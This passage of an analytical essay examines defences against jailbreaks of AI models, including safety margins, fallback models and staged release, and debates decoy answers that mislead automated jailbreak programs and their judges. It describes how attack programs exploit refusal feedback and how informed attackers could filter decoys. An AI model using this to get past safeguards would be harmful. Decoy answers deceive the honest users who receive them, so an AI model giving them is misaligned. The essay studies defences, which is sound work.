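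Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. An assessor can raise a rating above the calculated level but can't lower it. This limits the temptation to play down a serious jailbreak, though a developer that grades its own jailbreaks could still choose low scores for the four parts.

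### Limiting the damage when a safeguard fails

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A developer that accepts this can hedge, as the Germans did when they kept troops along the whole French coast in 1944.

One hedge is a "safety margin". The developer sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past them still obtains little of value. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model, and says that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June achieved only minor breaches. The margin works like a defended zone in front of a fortress, but it also blocks some honest users. By August the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

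Fable 5 also made false positives less disruptive. When a classifier blocked a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower.

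Rowe and Rothstein's rule for dealing with suspicious users shows why answering with a weaker model helps. If helping a hostile user would do 99 times as much harm as refusing an honest one, a safeguard should refuse when the chance of hostility is above 1%. If giving an honest user the weaker model's answer does only a quarter as much harm as refusing, the safeguard should switch models when that chance is above about 0.25%, so the developer can be much more cautious. The calculation assumes the weaker model can't do the same harm.

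A partial failure may also be tolerable when an attack requires many steps. The most successful participant in the first bounty got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions, even after combining several methods. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting full help with each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting it with all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that their classifiers could greatly reduce the danger from non-experts. The classifiers would offer less protection against an expert who needs help with only one step.

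Staged release limits how many people can exploit a mistake. In June 2026 Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and planned to widen access later. But a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards are strong, because these users have little reason to attack them and their version of the model had fewer safeguards.

A developer can also restrict what a fooled model can do, such as by cutting it off from the internet. These limits don't depend on what the model believes, but someone has to set them up correctly, and that didn't happen in the 2026 exercises where Claude models broke into real systems.

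The broadest hedge is to hold a model back. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause keeps the public from jailbreaking those models, but it doesn't affect models already released or those of other developers. FAR.AI's results suggest that attackers can often find a much easier target elsewhere. It is too early to tell whether the pause has reduced misuse.

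The table puts verified access with independent channels, because the check takes place outside the conversation.

| Posture | Matching safeguards | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside knowledge of the deceiver | Threat intelligence, bounties, training on known attacks | Sharma and colleagues: over 95% of attacks with unfamiliar techniques refused | A public method broke one system in 10 minutes |
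| Independent channels | Exchange classifiers, probes, verified access | Cunningham and colleagues: one serious weakness in 198,000 queries | Experts found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version |
| Judging what the enemy can do | Safe-completions, removal of dangerous knowledge | Yuan and colleagues: safer and more helpful answers, by OpenAI's own tests | AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5; Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 81% on a hacking test |
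| Organised testing of rival explanations | Red teams, government evaluators, severity scales | Testers exposed the weakness that led to exchange classifiers | Participants exploited the grading instead of the safeguard |
| Dispositions that survive being wrong | Safety margins, weaker fallback models, staged release, isolation, pauses | Early Fable 5 jailbreaks stayed minor, according to Anthropic | Missing isolation in the 2026 exercises |

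## Should safeguards deceive their attackers?

A developer could also deceive attackers. Jailbreakers use feedback from each attempt to improve the next, so a safeguard that gave convincing false answers instead of refusals would make that feedback unreliable. Similarly, a military target can send false information through a channel that its enemy is watching.

Daniel and colleagues argue that the side without the initiative has stronger motives to deceive, but that its deceptions tend to be limited in scope because it has less time to plan and may need its resources for the fighting. This is a reason to keep hopes for deceptive safeguards modest, though it applies only partly to AI developers, who can prepare false answers before release and produce them with little effort. But they have to prepare the answers without knowing which attacks will come.

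If false answers work by corrupting the feedback attackers get, they should mainly stop attackers who can't check them. This prediction is wrong if false answers also stop attackers who can easily test every answer.

### What honeypots taught computer security

A honeypot is a computer system that a defender sets up for intruders to attack. Rowe (2007) explains in *Deception in defense of computer systems from cyber-attack* that it has no ordinary users, so anyone who enters is suspect, and the defender can record attack methods that nobody has seen before. Simple honeypots imitate only the first steps of a connection. Elaborate ones let intruders log in, which fools more of them, but intruders could then use the honeypot to attack other computers.

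Intruders learned to look for signs of a honeypot, such as a computer with no email on it. Designers responded by copying files from real computers, then changing some details because identical copies also look suspicious. Rowe suggests making ordinary computers look like honeypots to scare intruders away.

Rowe also scored defensive deceptions from 1 to 10 for their suitability in computer systems, revising earlier scores from *A Model of Deception during Cyber-Attacks on Information Systems* (Rowe, 2004). The last column below is an inference.

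| Defensive deception | 2004 | 2007 | Possible counterpart in an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a false excuse for not obeying | 8 | 10 | Blaming a refusal on a technical fault |
| Pretending that a command worked | 10 | 9 | A convincing but useless answer |
| Planting false information | 7 | 9 | Wrong instructions |
| Delaying on purpose | 8 | 8 | Slow replies to suspicious users |
| Monitoring the attacker secretly | – | 8 | Silent logging |
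| Pretending to misunderstand | 9 | 7 | Answering a different, harmless question |
| Moving the attack to a safer machine | 6 | 6 | Switching to an isolated or weaker model |

These scores are expert judgements, and three of them changed by two points in three years. They still suggest that outright lies work well as a form of deception by computers, because users expect a computer to obey and report honestly.

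Rowe prefers lies that give the attacker an innocent explanation. In one set of rough estimates, a network failure has a relative likelihood of 0.10 and deliberate deception 0.01, so after one unexplained failure an attacker should still consider a network fault ten times as likely as a trick. Magruder's principle helps the defender here, because the lie fits what the attacker already expects. But excuses become less believable as faults accumulate. If a second, unrelated fault were 20 times as likely under deception as under a network failure, the odds would become two to one in favour of a trick.

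In *Research on Deception in Defense of Information Systems*, Rowe, Auguston and colleagues (2004) tried to lie sparingly. They note that skilled and determined testers usually gain control of a computer eventually, so they consider delay the only realistic aim.

Decoys may still help when attackers know about them. In *The Tularosa study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues had over 130 professional security testers attack a network for two days. They varied whether the network used deception and whether they mentioned deception to the testers. In 2021, members of the team reported that decoys affected attackers most when the attackers had heard that deception was present. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* describes similar evidence from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers become less confident when they know a company runs honeypots.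 Yet 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise their honeypots.

### Decoy answers from language models

Most automated jailbreak programs use a language model to judge whether each answer is a success. Zhao, Peng and colleagues designed a defence called ProAct to fool that judge (*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, 2025). ProAct acts only when the protected model refuses a request. A second model then receives a short summary of the request and writes a reply that looks harmful but contains nothing useful, often a meaningless string presented as encoded instructions. A third model checks whether the reply would pass for a real jailbreak and sends it back for revision if not. If the reply fools the judge, the attacking program reports success and stops.

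To show why refusals help attackers, the team examined attacks that had eventually beaten an input filter. Of these, 12% succeeded on the first step, 80% by the fourth and all by the fifth. The total had to reach 100% because the sample excludes attacks that never succeeded. The rise also reflects both feedback from refusals and the extra tries.

The main experiment used four attack programs, six models and four sets of harmful requests. With ProAct, the attack success rate fell below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations. On one set of requests, the strongest program, which attacks over several turns, still succeeded 9 to 64% of the time with ProAct, depending on the model, compared with 54 to 100% without it. ProAct can't respond to an attack that gets past the model on the first try, because there is no refusal to replace.

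ProAct also had an advantage that real defenders may lack. It tested its decoys on GPT-4.1-mini, the same model the attacking programs used as their judge. This doesn't fully explain the decoys' success, though, because GPT-5 rated a sample of them 4.52 out of 5 for compliance, compared with 4.80 from GPT-4.1-mini.

Other defences try to keep the attacker busy instead of ending the attack. In *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), four cooperating agents delay a suspected attacker, give vague answers that look like progress, and record the attacker's methods. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) describes a "bait model" that adds decoys and follow-up questions to find out what the user wants. The paper scores each decoy on how attractive it is and how much usable harmful content it contains, two qualities that are hard to separate.

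In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) protected web applications from AI hackers, so their work concerns break-ins rather than jailbreaks. A language model read each application's source code and planned a honeypot tailored to it. Once an intruder had revealed itself, the system sent all the intruder's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, where a successful attack did no harm.

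| Defence | Attackers | Success without decoys | Success with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAct, added to an output filter | The strongest of four jailbreak programs | 8–26% | 0–2% |
| HoneyTrap, on four older models | Scripted conversations of 3 to 10 turns | 11–26%, with the best rival defence | 6–14% |
| Gingerbread House, 40 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 13% |
| Gingerbread House, 20 new tasks | ARTEX, an attack program | 75% | 0% |

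### Attackers who know about the decoys

Zhao, Peng and colleagues did not test ProAct against an attacker who knew how it worked. Li and colleagues ran an "adaptive" test, in which attacks succeeded 2 to 17% of the time, but by "adaptive" they meant fitting a whole attack into one carefully built message. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied by tailoring attacks to them, so the low success rates in the table probably overstate the protection against an informed attacker.

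Whether an attacker knows about the decoys could matter a lot. Suppose that 1% of attempts truly succeed and the safeguard answers all the others with decoys. A program that stops at its first apparent success will stop after one try, with a 1% chance of having a real answer. If the safeguard refused those attempts instead, the program would have a 95% chance of getting a real answer within 300 tries.

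An attacker who knows about the decoys will keep going and collect about 3 real answers and 297 decoys. If the attacker's test passes every real answer but also 10% of the decoys, about 33 answers remain, and only 9% of them are real. If it passes just 0.1% of the decoys, over 90% of the remaining answers are real.

A decoy policy that attackers know about protects best when they can't easily check the answers. A criminal who asks for malicious software can often run it to see whether it works, but checking a laboratory procedure may take weeks and scarce materials. Decoys may therefore be more useful against biological misuse than against cyberattacks, though no experiment seems to have compared the two.

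An attacker that recognises one decoy can still be fooled by another. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, and in five of those its report correctly labelled something else as a decoy.

### Unwanted side effects

The CIA's 1981 paper on deception maxims warns that deceptions can have subtle, unwanted side effects. It calls this the "Monkey's Paw", after W. W. Jacobs's story in which wishes come true with terrible consequences. For example, the decoy sites that Germany built for its V-2 rockets helped R. V. Jones estimate that the Germans intended to fire about 800 rockets a month, close to the true figure of 900.

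Decoys can reveal a plan because a sensible planner builds them in proportion to the real thing. Invented numbers show how the inference could work. Suppose an analyst finds 40 decoy sites, knows that the enemy builds two decoys for every real site, and knows that a real site can launch 40 rockets a month. The intended rate of fire is then

40 × ½ × 40 = 800 rockets a month.

The analyst doesn't need to find any real sites, but does need to recognise the decoys. Someone who thought all 60 sites were real would expect 2,400 rockets a month. The ratio of decoys to real sites matters just as much, since assuming one decoy per real site would give an estimate of 1,600.

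Decoy answers could reveal a safeguard's workings in the same way. An attacker who disguises a request and recognises the reply as a decoy learns that the disguise failed. A decoy that closely fits the hidden request reveals more than a brief refusal would, because it also shows what the safeguard detected the request to be about.

Decoys could also mislead the people who test safeguards. Bug bounties and government evaluations help developers only if testers can tell when an attack has worked. With decoys in place, testers might report jailbreaks that aren't real, and journalists might repeat the reports. The developer could switch the decoys off for approved testers, but those testers would then no longer be testing the system that the public uses.

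### The wrongly suspected user

The most serious harm from decoys falls on honest users. In the earlier classifier example, they sent about 98% of the blocked requests, so if the developer replaced every block with a decoy, they would get about 98% of the decoys. A false answer about a poison is more dangerous than a refusal because a nurse may act on it instead of looking for help elsewhere.

ProAct's decoys are supposed to be meaningless, which makes this less likely than it would be with plausible wrong instructions. Zhao, Peng and colleagues report that ProAct didn't reduce the models' scores on a standard test of following instructions. But that test consists of ordinary tasks, which a model has little reason to refuse, so it provides almost no evidence about the users at risk, whose honest questions look dangerous.

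Rowe and Rothstein's rule for lying to suspicious users applies here too. If using a decoy instead of a refusal does nine times as much harm with an honest user as it does good with a hostile one, the decoy is better only when the chance that the user is hostile exceeds 90%. In the classifier example, two independent blocks raise that chance to only 78%. A third would raise it above 99%, but an honest specialist's blocks are rarely independent.

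The case for decoys is therefore stronger once an attacker has done something that no honest user would do. Roh and colleagues waited for such an act before moving an intruder to the isolated copy. Such clear proof is rare in conversation, because almost any question could have an innocent purpose.

### The promise of honesty

Developers have also promised that their models will be honest. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should basically never lie to the people it talks to or actively deceive them. It also says that giving a deliberately weakened answer while pretending otherwise is dishonest. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to mislead users by default. A decoy answer seems to break both promises.

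Even if a separate program wrote the decoys, users would reasonably feel that the system had lied to them, because they see only one system. Keeping the model itself from lying still has some value, since training it to lie to suspicious users could make it more willing to lie to others.

A better reply is that deception can be justified when the alternative is much worse. Rowe makes this argument for computers under serious attack, provided the lies rarely reach legitimate users. Rowe and colleagues add that deceiving bad people may even increase the trust of good ones, as an inquisitive police force can. They offer no evidence for this, and the comparison seems weak. When police trick a burglar, other people don't start doubting what they read, but they might if a system whose main job is to answer questions lied to attackers.

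If users knew that a safeguard gave decoy answers to requests it flagged, legitimate users would doubt its real answers too. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of a biologist's requests. The biologist would know that about one answer in twenty might be deliberately false, but not which one, and would have to check them all. Keeping the policy secret would prevent this doubt only until someone exposed the policy, and users would then doubt past answers as well.

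### Defences that don't lie

Plain refusal is the simplest alternative to deception. It gives the attacker feedback, but the developer can limit this by using the same wording whichever safeguard stopped the request. Strong safeguards may also hold up when the attacker gets some feedback, as Claude Fable 5's did against Anthropic's automated attacker.

With silent logging, the developer refuses harmful requests as usual but doesn't reveal that it has linked them to others or that a reviewer is examining the account. If it later closes the account, the attacker can't easily tell which request led to the closure. The method suits attacks that split a task into innocent-looking parts, because the evidence builds up over many requests. But the developer may give the attacker real help while it watches, so it can't wait long when the possible harm is severe.

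Whether silent logging is deceptive depends on the definition of deception. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) uses one that includes intentionally preventing someone from acquiring a true belief. Under that definition, hiding an investigation from its subject is deception, although it involves no lie. A developer can remove most of the objection by telling all users that it monitors for misuse, without announcing each alert.

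Developers can also put decoys where honest users never go, which is why ordinary honeypots are acceptable. For example, a company could plant false passwords or fake model weights on its internal network. An intruder who took them would trigger an alarm, and nobody who asked the model a question would get a false answer.
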